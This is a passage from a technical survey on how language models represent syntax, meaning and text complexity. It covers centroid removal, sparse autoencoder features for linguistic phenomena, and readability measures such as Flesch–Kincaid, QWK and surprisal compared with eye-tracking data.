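|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Its semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Its syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| A wrong semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
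| A wrong syntactic centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Each removal lowered the score on the matching test and had little effect on the other. The classifier's fall from 0.85 to 0.10 is less conclusive than it looks, because Acevedo and colleagues trained it on the intact vectors of the twins, which also supplied the centroids, and did not retrain it after the removal. Removing a template's average vector takes away exactly the information such a classifier would use. A new probe trained on the altered vectors might still detect the template. The amnesic experiments on BERT checked for this kind of leftover information by training new probes until none could succeed. Paraphrase recall was still 0.66 after the meaning centroid was removed, so a single centroid is far from containing all of the meaning.

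### Why removing syntax hurts one measure of meaning and helps another

Acevedo and colleagues found mixed results for meaning when they removed syntax. The neighbourhoods of originals and paraphrases became less alike, but recall rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Recall also rose in the two smaller models, by 9 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen. These are single runs without error estimates, so the rise in Qwen may be noise.

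Acevedo and colleagues offer an intuition for why neighbourhood similarity falls. Removing meaning from two sentences with the same template leaves their grammatical structure intact, so syntax twins still match. Removing syntax may also remove information that affects meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. This is plausible, since word order distinguishes "Dogs chase cats" from "Cats chase dogs", but it doesn't explain why paraphrases become easier to find once that information is gone.

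The two measures can disagree because recall depends on whether a sentence is close to its own paraphrase, while the neighbourhood score depends on whether two sentences that are close together have paraphrases that are also close together. The neighbourhood score doesn't use the distance between a sentence and its own paraphrase.

Shared syntax could raise the neighbourhood score even when meanings are unrelated. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We should fairly distribute the tasks" have the same template. If their paraphrases are both passive, as in "The rules must be followed with care" and "The tasks should be distributed fairly", the two sentences may be neighbours in both sets only because of their grammar. Removing syntax would separate such pairs and lower the score without removing any meaning. It would also raise recall if some sentences had been closest to a wrong paraphrase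 with a similar structure.

Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to choose the structure of each paraphrase at random, so that sentences with the same template no longer had paraphrases with the same template. If the neighbourhood score then did not change when syntax was removed, the apparent loss of meaning would have been a loss of shared grammar.

The original intuition may still be partly right, because recall is an easy test. The alternatives to the correct paraphrase are mostly sentences about other things, so a vector could still match it by topic even if it no longer encoded who did what to whom. Acevedo and colleagues also describe subtracting the average of all sentence vectors before measuring recall, but not before measuring neighbourhoods. If all the centroids share that average, removing any one of them could disrupt the neighbourhoods more. And because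 each recall score comes from the best layer, the rise to 0.90 may not come from the layers where the neighbourhood score fell most.

### When the two directions overlap

Two centroids that aren't perpendicular share part of their content. For example, the centroids *S* = (1, 1, 0) and *T* = (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The vector *X* = (4, 2, 1) has a squared length, or squared norm, of 16 + 4 + 1 = 21.

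To remove *S* from *X*, one computes *X* · *S* = 6 and |*S*|² = 2, then subtracts (6/2) × *S* = (3, 3, 0), which leaves (1, −1, 1). To remove *T* instead, one computes *X* · *T* = 5 and |*T*|² = 2, then subtracts (5/2) × *T* = (2.5, 0, 2.5), which leaves (1.5, 2, −1.5). The table shows the squared norm along each centroid before and after removal.

| Vector | Along *S* | Along *T* |
|---|---|---|
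| *X* = (4, 2, 1) | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Without *S*: (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 2.0 |
| Without *T*: (1.5, 2, −1.5) | 6.1 | 0 |

Removing either syntax or meaning also takes away most of the part along the other's centroid. The original shares, 18 / 21 = 86% for syntax and 12.5 / 21 = 60% for meaning, add up to 145% because both include the content that *S* and *T* have in common.

In Appendix G, Acevedo and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first subtract the average of all sentence vectors, which leaves a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between *S* and *T*. They then remove from *S* its projection along *T*, so that the part they share isn't counted twice. In the example, *S* becomes (0.5, 1, −0.5), and the shares become 39% for syntax and 60% for meaning, with 2% left over (figures are rounded).

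This makes the total correct, but it counts all the shared content as meaning. If they had instead removed from *T* its projection along *S*, the shares would have been 86% for syntax and 13% for meaning. The choice matters much less when the overlap is small. For example, if each centroid held 20% of the squared norm and their cosine similarity were 0.1, the adjusted share would typically be about 16%.

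They do use the reverse order in another analysis, which follows Pythia 6.9B through training. Syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared norm very early in training, and the semantic share grew later. The shared content counts as syntax in that analysis and as meaning in the main one, so the shares are not directly comparable between the two analyses.

### How far the centroid results reach

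Even in the central layers, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the vector's squared norm. Acevedo and colleagues suspect that averages capture only part of syntax and meaning, and that the rest of the vector also holds information that isn't strictly linguistic. Squared norm is an imperfect measure of importance, since a small component of the vector can still determine what the model does next.

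Language models wrote the sentences, which were all English declaratives of at most ten words. Sentences this short leave little room for nested clauses or for pronouns that refer back across several sentences. Matching by part of speech also means the syntactic centroid can reflect word classes as much as the tree that connects the words. Twins share few words on average, but many of the shared words are likely to be function words such as *the* and *we*, which would remain after averaging.

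Acevedo and colleagues show that simple linear operations can partly separate syntax from meaning in the vectors. They did not alter any vectors while a model was generating text, so it remains open whether the model treats syntax and meaning separately when it predicts a word. They suggest using the centroids to steer a model towards a particular structure or meaning, which would test this directly.

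### Models trained to keep syntax and meaning apart

Some researchers tried to train models to separate syntax from meaning before others looked for this separation in ordinary language models. In 2019, Mingda Chen and colleagues trained an encoder that gave each sentence two vectors, one for syntax and one for meaning. The model had to reconstruct a sentence from its own syntax vector and its paraphrase's meaning vector, which encourages the meaning vector to hold only what the two sentences share. ParaBART, a 2021 model by James Huang and colleagues, applied a similar idea to a pre-trained transformer. It learned to write a paraphrase from a sentence's meaning vector and the parse tree that the paraphrase should have.

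In both projects, the researchers added training objectives to separate syntax from meaning. For ParaBART, they trained a second network to recover syntax from the meaning vector and penalised the encoder when that network succeeded. This reduced the syntactic information in the meaning vector but did not eliminate it.

These difficulties suggest that giving a model separate vectors for syntax and meaning doesn't determine what information each one holds. A little syntax in the meaning vector can still help the model reconstruct a sentence, so training has to discourage it. The boundary between syntax and meaning also depends on the training examples. If the paraphrases often switch between active and passive, the encoder learns to treat that choice as syntax, even though it can change what a sentence emphasises. A standard language model is trained only to predict the next word. That training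 doesn't penalise directions that mix syntax and meaning, and such directions can improve its predictions.

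## Sparse autoencoder features for grammar and meaning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns tens of thousands of directions from a model's hidden states without labels. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to, whereas to look for a syntax direction they have to decide in advance what counts as syntax and collect sentences that vary in it. SAEs are meant to replace polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, with sparse features that each respond to one thing.

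### Superposition and the training of a sparse autoencoder

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model can store more properties than it has units because few of them are present at any one token. A hidden state is then a sum of directions,

*h* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>m</sub>*f*<sub>m</sub>

where *m* is larger than the number of units and most of the amounts *a* are zero.

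In the smallest case, two properties share one unit. Suppose a simile adds to the unit's value and a tag question, such as *isn't it?*, subtracts from it, so a value of 3 indicates a simile and −2 indicates a tag question. If each occurs independently at 1% of tokens, they coincide at only 0.01%. When they do, the unit's value is 3 − 2 = 1, which looks like a weak simile. The model can therefore store two properties in one unit with only rare errors.

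An SAE tries to recover the separate amounts. Its encoder turns the hidden state into a longer list of activations *z*, one per sparse feature, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one sparse feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 features per unit, which gives 73,728 features for the 2,304 units of Gemma 2 2B. Training minimizes the average over many tokens of

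loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(|*z*<sub>1</sub>| + |*z*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*z*<sub>m</sub>|)

The first part penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity so that few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

For the shared unit, a good encoder computes *z*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(*h*) and *z*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(−*h*), and the decoder computes *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>. If *h* is 3, the activations are (3, 0). The activations (5, 2) would rebuild it equally well, but their penalty is 7λ instead of 3λ. The penalty also pulls correct activations towards zero. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when *z*<sub>1</sub> is 2.9, not 3. Many newer SAEs therefore drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features. A feature that is never among the strongest then gets no training signal, so *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large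 Language Models* (2026) adds a second loss, computed from a reconstruction that uses only these "dead" features.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss has no term for grammar or meaning. The autoencoder learns directions that reduce reconstruction error on many tokens, so whether its features match linguistic categories has to be tested.

### A search for 145 linguistic phenomena

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest search so far. The researchers used SAEs at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and took 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. The phenomena cover morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics (how people use language in context, for example to be polite). For each phenomenon, they prepared 50 sentences that contain it and made the smallest edit to each sentence that removes it. For example, removing the simile from "Her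 eyes shine like stars" leaves "Her eyes shine".

They then measured how well each sparse feature tracks the edit. A feature counts as "on" when its activation reaches its median. Here is an example with invented numbers for 50 pairs:

| | Off without the simile | On without the simile |
|---|---|---|
| On with the simile | 36 | 4 |
| Off with the simile | 9 | 1 |

The feature is off without the simile in 45 pairs. Adding the simile turns it on in 36 of those pairs, so its sufficiency is 0.80. The feature is on with the simile in 40 pairs, and removing the simile turns it off in 36 of those, so its necessity is 0.90. The representation score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.85.

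The features that Jing and colleagues selected had average scores ranging from 0.75 for morphology to 0.82 for syntax in English, and from 0.64 for morphology to 0.86 for syntax in Chinese. These scores are probably too high, because the researchers chose and scored the features on the same sentences. The edits also change the words, so a feature that responded only to the word *like* would score well for similes if most of the examples contained it.

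A separate score measures how well a feature controls what the model writes. Jing and colleagues set a feature's activation to 10 or to 0 while the model wrote, and GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent. They did the same with random features from the same layer. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Phenomenon | Layer | Raised to 10 | Random, raised | Set to 0 | Random, set to 0 | Control score |
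|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 | 22.9 |
| Causality | 22 | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 | 12.0 |
| Simile | 26 | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 31 | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 | 46.9 |

The control score compares each success rate with its random baseline. For politeness, raising the feature lifted the success rate 28 points above the baseline out of a possible 68, or 41%. With the feature set to zero, the success rate was 44%, of which 24 points, or 55%, were above the baseline. The control score is the harmonic mean of 41% and 55%, which is 46.9%.

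Politeness is the only clear success in both directions. With 50 trials per condition, the difference between 48% and 44% for past tense is two outputs. Jing and colleagues suggest that several features share control of a phenomenon, so the others compensate when one is missing. But acting on up to four related features in the same layer did little better than acting on one. The compensating features might also be in other layers, which this test did not cover.

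Jing and colleagues also divided the layers into four stages according to which phenomena were most active in 50 English sentences. They assign morphology and basic syntax to layers 0–2, complex syntax to layers 3–8, discourse and pragmatics to layers 9–16, and figurative language and other "deep semantics" to layers 17–31. This order resembles the pipeline once claimed for BERT, but the stages overlap. Metaphor is among the top ten phenomena in both layers 3–8 and layers 17–31, and politeness is in both of the last two stages. The activations of English syntax features grow from 0.12 at layer 0 to 2.59 at layer 30, so these features remain active after the early stages. Activations grow in all four categories, possibly just because the hidden-state vectors get longer as layers add to them.

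### Grammatical features shared across languages

If a sparse feature represents a grammatical category rather than particular words, it should do so in several languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested this in 23 languages with Llama 3 8B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. At the middle layer of each model, they trained a probe for every combination of language and category, such as gender in French. For each probe, they estimated how much each sparse feature contributed to the output and kept the 32 that contributed most.

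The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the lists. For two languages, a 50% overlap would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features on each list. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap was about as high in Llama 3 as in Aya, although over 90% of Llama 3's training text was English.

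The probes also relied mostly on features shared across languages. When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that mattered in at least two languages, average probe accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the quarter shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%. The features were fairly specific, with an average overlap of 13.9% between those for different categories. The overlap was 40.6% for masculine gender and singular number, which many languages express in one word, such as French *il*.

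That ablation shows only what the probes use. To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues fixed a single feature at an unusually high or low value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other categories. However, they had to tune the values for each language and category, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. They also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the translations.

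Jing and colleagues seem to have found the opposite pattern. Across 24 phenomena that exist in both English and Chinese, the two languages shared more features for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax. The choice of languages may explain the difference. Chinese has almost no inflection, so an English feature for the past tense or the plural has little to respond to in Chinese. The study of agreement units in Gemma is consistent with this explanation, because English shared far fewer of them with Chinese than with Russian.

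### Features for words and notation

A common complaint is that sparse features mostly detect particular tokens. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, list 58 features in one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B that respond specifically to the word *the*. They attribute this to the training method rather than the model. An ordinary SAE treats each token separately, as if it had no context, so its training doesn't favor a feature for the topic of a passage over one for a frequent word.

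A small 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, found a related pattern in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. It used 241 sets of texts, each expressing one thing in different forms, such as "2 + 2" and "two plus two", so "syntax" here mainly means notation. For each form, the study identified "specialist" features, which were much more active on that form than on unrelated texts. Two forms of the same topic shared few of these features. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma.

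The pattern across all features grouped the texts by topic instead. Texts on the same topic in different forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 in GPT-2, compared with 0.14 for texts on different topics. In Gemma the figures were 0.83 and 0.70, though the body of the study gives higher values with the same gap. The study interprets this as two tiers, with specialist features encoding notation and the full set of features encoding meaning. But an SAE learns to reconstruct the hidden state, so the full set of activations should preserve much of the similarity already present in the hidden states. The grouping by topic could therefore come from the model and be weak evidence about the features. "Meaning" is also too strong a term for categories as broad as mathematics, Python and casual conversation.

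### Separating slow features from fast ones

Bhalla and colleagues tried to change what an SAE learns by using the different rates at which topic and part of speech change. In a paragraph about photosynthesis, the topic stays the same from one token to the next, while the part of speech changes almost every time. Their Temporal SAE has about 16,000 features and reserves 20% of them for slowly changing, "high-level" information. The loss has two terms for reconstructing the hidden state, one using only the high-level features and one using all the features, and a contrastive term that rewards high-level features for staying similar between neighbouring tokens.

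The contrastive term compares several texts at once. Let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations at a token of text *i* and those at the preceding token of text *j*, where *i* and *j* may be the same text. For each text *i*, the term is

−log( exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>) )

plus a matching term with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. With two texts, a token whose similarity is 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other text's token gives 0.37. If the high-level activations never changed at all, both similarities would be 1 and the result would be 0.69. Training therefore can't succeed by making the features constant. They have to be steady within a text and different between texts.

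Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 20 active features per token. They compared these with Matryoshka SAEs, which also divide features into a high-level group and the rest but have no contrastive term. In Gemma, both kinds explained 75% of the variance in the hidden states. On a measure of how abruptly activations change, where lower is smoother, the Temporal SAE scored 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for the rest. The Matryoshka SAE's high-level features were less smooth than the rest, scoring 0.15 against 0.12.

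Bhalla and colleagues then trained probes on the features to predict the subject of an exam question (semantics), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). Temporal SAEs did clearly better on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The contrastive term seems responsible for the improvement. When they replaced it in Pythia with a plain penalty on change between neighbouring tokens, the accuracy of probes on five features fell by 0.07 for subject and 0.10 for question, and rose by 0.01 for part of speech.

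Bhalla and colleagues found that information about subject and question is concentrated in the high-level features, but part-of-speech information is spread equally over both groups of features. They attribute this to the training setup, which makes the high-level features reconstruct as much of the hidden state as they can, including the grammatical information it contains.

Slow and fast features also don't correspond exactly to meaning and syntax. Who does what to whom is part of a sentence's meaning, but it can change with every clause. A slow feature for the topic "pets" would be equally active on "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs". Tense is part of grammar, yet a story may stay in the past tense for pages. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests features against concepts closer to sentence meaning, each pairing a word with a position, such as *actor*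 as the subject. Ordinary SAEs matched these concepts less well than SAEs trained with the concept labels, as one would expect.

The 20% share is also a guess. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) learn each feature's speed during training. A feature's state at each token is λ times its previous state plus (1 − λ) times its new activation, where λ now stands for persistence. At λ = 0.9, half of the state remains after about seven tokens. Most features were fast, and a few were slow. A probe on the slowest features predicted the text's current subject nearly as well as one on features chosen using subject labels. This supports the idea that topics change slowly, but suggests that far fewer than 20% of features need to be slow.

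### Comparison with ordinary probes

Someone who wants to detect a known property could skip the SAE and train a probe on the hidden state. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a linear probe on up to 128 SAE features, choosing those whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They tested this probe against five standard methods applied to the hidden state. They included conditions where clean features might help, such as few examples, classes of unequal size, wrong labels or a change in the type of text.

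Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes had no overall advantage over standard probes in any condition. SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets when both methods used only the last token. They won on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use all the tokens, and on 8.7% when both methods could.

In one of their examples, a feature identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A feature that appears to represent a concept can therefore be tied to the words of one language, unlike the gender feature, which worked in 15 languages.

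Another feature responded to ungrammatical text. Its output often differed from the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. On sentences where the original label conflicted with the majority vote of three language models, the feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe. This is a success for an SAE, although Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary probe could also have revealed the labelling problem.

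Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs as mainly useful for discovery, because they can reveal a property nobody was looking for. When the researchers applied a Temporal SAE to a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, features for formal language and transition phrases led them to notice that the rejected answers averaged 49 tokens, compared with 38 for the preferred ones. Kantamneni and colleagues say that their results don't settle how useful SAEs are overall, and that even a model's true features might improve a probe only slightly. An SAE, like a model's layers, can only rearrange the information it receives. Performing worse than a probe shows that SAE features are not especially useful for classification, but it doesn't show that they are artificial.

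Evaluations from 2026 cast doubt on whether SAEs recover the directions a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. If the same holds in language models, an SAE could easily have dozens of features for the word *the* and still miss a rare construction.

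They also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. These scored similarly to normal SAEs on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). However, this constraint still leaves room for learning. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with a learned direction, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With fixed directions, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and editing was clearly worse. Probing with single features could still match the normal SAE, so that test is weak evidence that a feature is real.

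Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six standard tests and found that two can give an SAE lower scores the longer it trains. The most reliable test used the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even this test distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

These problems matter for claims about grammar because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any phenomenon by chance. To test how much of the match depends on what the SAE has learned, researchers could repeat the search for the 145 phenomena in an SAE with fixed random directions and score the selected features on new sentences.

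## What text complexity and readability are

To look for text complexity inside an embedding, researchers need texts labelled by complexity. The labels in existing datasets measure at least five different things, but papers often call all of them "readability" or "difficulty".

| Term | What it refers to | Typical label |
|---|---|---|
| Text complexity | Vocabulary, structure and content that tend to make a text hard | A score from a formula, or the level a writer aimed at |
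| Readability | How easily a given group of readers can read and understand the text | Answers to comprehension questions |
| Judged difficulty | How hard people think the text is | A level chosen by raters, or a choice of the easier of two texts |
| Reading effort | What it costs to read the text, moment by moment | Eye movements or reading times |
| Proficiency | How well the writer commands the language | The writer's exam result or course level |

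A person can read a sentence quickly without understanding it. For example, every word in "The fund is long gold and short oil" is short and common, so a ten-year-old may read it quickly but not know what it means.

### Levels for texts and levels for writers

Many datasets take their labels from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR). Its six levels are A1 and A2 for beginners, B1 and B2 for intermediate learners, and C1 and C2 for advanced learners. The levels describe people, so the meaning of a text's level depends on whether it refers to the reader or the writer. For *Ace-CEFR* (2025), language experts assigned levels to 890 short English passages based on how difficult the language was. *Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment* (2026) uses 720 pieces of writing from Estonian exams, where B1 means that the writer met the B1 requirements.

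A label for the writer's proficiency and a label for the text's difficulty can differ for the same text. A proficient writer can write a very simple letter, and a beginner's mistakes can make an essay hard to follow. UniversalCEFR, a collection of about 506,000 texts, contains both learners' writing and reference texts. *ComplexityMT* (2026), a study of text complexity and machine translation, uses only the reference texts and codes their levels from 1 to 6.

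Because the levels are ordered, a prediction of A2 for an A1 text is a smaller mistake than a prediction of C2. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes this into account. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) gives the weight for confusing level *i* with level *j* on a scale of *N* levels:

*w*<sub>ij</sub> = (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)²

QWK = 1 − (Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub>*O*<sub>ij</sub>) / (Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub>*E*<sub>ij</sub>)

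*O*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of texts at level *i* that the model placed at level *j*. *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected by chance, if the model assigned each level as often as it did but to texts picked at random.

Suppose a test has six texts, one at each level, and two models each get four right. The first swaps the A1 and A2 texts, and the second swaps the A1 and C2 texts. The factor (*N* − 1)² cancels, so only the squared errors matter.

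| Model's mistake | Squared errors | Expected by chance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps A1 and A2 | 2 | 35 | 0.94 |
| Swaps A1 and C2 | 50 | 35 | −0.43 |

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and a negative score is worse than chance. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) warns that QWK is sensitive to how the labels are distributed. If the test had three B1 and three B2 texts and a model swapped one of each, the squared errors would again add up to 2, but the total expected by chance would be only 3, so QWK would be 0.33. A lower QWK on one dataset than on another therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes larger mistakes there.

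### What a readability formula measures

The cheapest label comes from a formula. J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed the best-known one for the US Navy in 1975, building on the work of Rudolf Flesch. It estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

Flesch–Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

"The horse raced past the barn fell" has seven words and seven syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 = −1.06, which is below the first year of school. "The dog ran past the barn fast" has the same number of words and syllables, so it gets the same grade. But psycholinguists have used the first sentence since 1970 as an example of one that is very hard to parse. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that readers take *raced* as the main verb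 and have to abandon that reading when they reach *fell*. The sentence means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell."

Adding "that was" makes the horse sentence much easier to parse, but the formula gives "The horse that was raced past the barn fell" a higher grade, −0.28, because it has two more words. The Automated Readability Index, which counts letters instead of syllables, rates the horse sentence as harder than the dog sentence (0.9 against −1.8 before rounding), but only because *horse* and *raced* have more letters than *dog* and *ran*.

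A search that uses the Flesch–Kincaid grade as its target will therefore find, at best, where a model encodes the length of sentences and words. A probe could predict the grade perfectly without any information about parse trees. In BERT, probes could predict sentence length best at layer 3, so such a search might seem to locate complexity in the early layers when it had only located length. This mistake is easy to miss because long sentences and long words often go with difficult content in ordinary prose. Pairs like the horse and dog sentences, which have equal counts but differ in difficulty, would expose it.

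### How people judge difficulty

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) examines what people consider when they judge how readable a text is. The study used 897 explanations that GPT-4 had written in answer to "why" questions. Three people rated each explanation as elementary, high school or graduate level and gave their reasons. Each explanation was labeled with the majority rating.

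Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons raters gave for their judgements of 90 of these explanations, 30 at each level. Wording was the most common reason at every level. For example, one rater thought *adherence* was too advanced for elementary school. For the two higher levels, raters also often said that the topic belonged to a particular stage of education, such as undergraduate chemistry. They mentioned examples and analogies mainly for elementary texts. This suggests that topic and content strongly influence such judgements, though the evidence is limited to 90 explanations from one dataset, and the reasons people give aren't always their actual reasons.

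The paper then tested how well automatic measures agree with the labels in five English datasets, which record different things. For CLEAR, about 1,100 people made some 111,000 comparisons, each time choosing the easier of two passages. The summaries of scientific papers are labeled with the level an expert writer aimed for, and the school science texts with the grade of their curriculum. Only the two sets of explanations have levels chosen by raters. The table gives rank correlations without their signs, because some scores measure ease and others difficulty. A value of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the same order.

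| Measure | CLEAR | Science summaries | GPT-4 explanations | Human explanations | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Number of difficult words | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Classifier for clarity | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Classifier for expertise required | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
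| Llama 3.3 70B, asked for a level | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Llama, a general language model, matched the labels better than any traditional measure on all five datasets. Of the two classifiers, which have the same design, the one trained to rate how much expertise a text demands did well, but the one trained to rate how clear and well constructed it is did very badly. Belem and colleagues suggest that nearly all the texts were clear and correct, which left the clarity classifier little to distinguish. The difference between the classifiers' results fits the idea that raters respond to content.

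On the GPT-4 explanations, a plain word count did almost as well as Llama (0.46 against 0.49), because the explanations people judged harder tended to be longer. A probe trained on these labels could score well by measuring length.

### Reading effort and surprisal

Eye movements show how difficult a text is during reading, whereas judgements are made afterwards. Readers look longer at difficult words, skip fewer of them and jump back more often. *Surprisal Takes It All* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 360 native English speakers reading 30 news articles, each in its original form and in a version simplified by language teachers. The main analysis covers the 180 who read for general comprehension. For each sentence, the researchers calculated how much a readability score and the eye movements changed between the two versions, then correlated the two changes.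 A good score should change most where simplification helped readers most. Since both versions have the same content, differences in topic can't produce the correlation.

Among the measures they tested was surprisal, which is high when a word is improbable in its context:

surprisal of a word = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Gruteke Klein and colleagues took the probabilities from a small language model, Pythia 70M, and averaged surprisal over the words of each sentence. "Integration cost" in the table measures the distance between words that depend on each other.

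| Change in | Reading speed | Time on each word | Words skipped | Backward jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Coleman–Liau index (letters and sentences) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Average integration cost | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average word length | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Average surprisal | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Surprisal comes first or ties for first in every column, but the paper's title overstates the result. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation, and word length does equally well on two of the four measures. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, because only about 30 people read each version of a text.

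The researchers later expanded the study to 638 adults, 278 of them non-native speakers, in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*. They added two commercial systems used in education and six large language models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, the model that agreed best with the labels in the study by Belem and colleagues. All eight predicted reading effort poorly.

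Topic may explain part of this contrast. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared different texts instead of two versions of one text, most readability methods did better, especially the traditional formulas. But topic can't explain all of it, because Llama still reached 0.57 on the science summaries, which also came in several versions of the same content. The level a writer aims at and the time a reader spends on each word seem to be different quantities, so a search for one may not find the other. Comprehension is also a separate quantity, since several studies found that adult native speakers read simplified texts with clearly less effort but understood them hardly any better.

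Surprisal also fails to account for much of the difficulty of the horse sentence. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) discusses an experiment with similar sentences, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", in which someone feeds lamb to the girl. Readers spent over 300 milliseconds longer on *remained* and the two words after it than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb". The surprisal of such words in GPT-2 rose by about 4 bits. In ordinary text, reading time increases by roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, so this rise predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds.

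The models' probabilities may be at fault, rather than surprisal as a measure. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on reading times for sentences of this kind, and its surprisal then predicted the delays on sentences it had not seen. The fine-tuned models still could not account for difficulty that seems to come from readers' limited memory. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) measured that kind of difficulty by varying the distance between a main verb and the words it depends on. People slowed down more than surprisal predicted, whatever the model's size or design. The paper also found that the overall match between surprisal and reading times mostly reflects word length and frequency. Integration cost did badly on the news articles, perhaps only because teachers' edits to news rarely change the structures that strain memory.

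### How much depends on the reader

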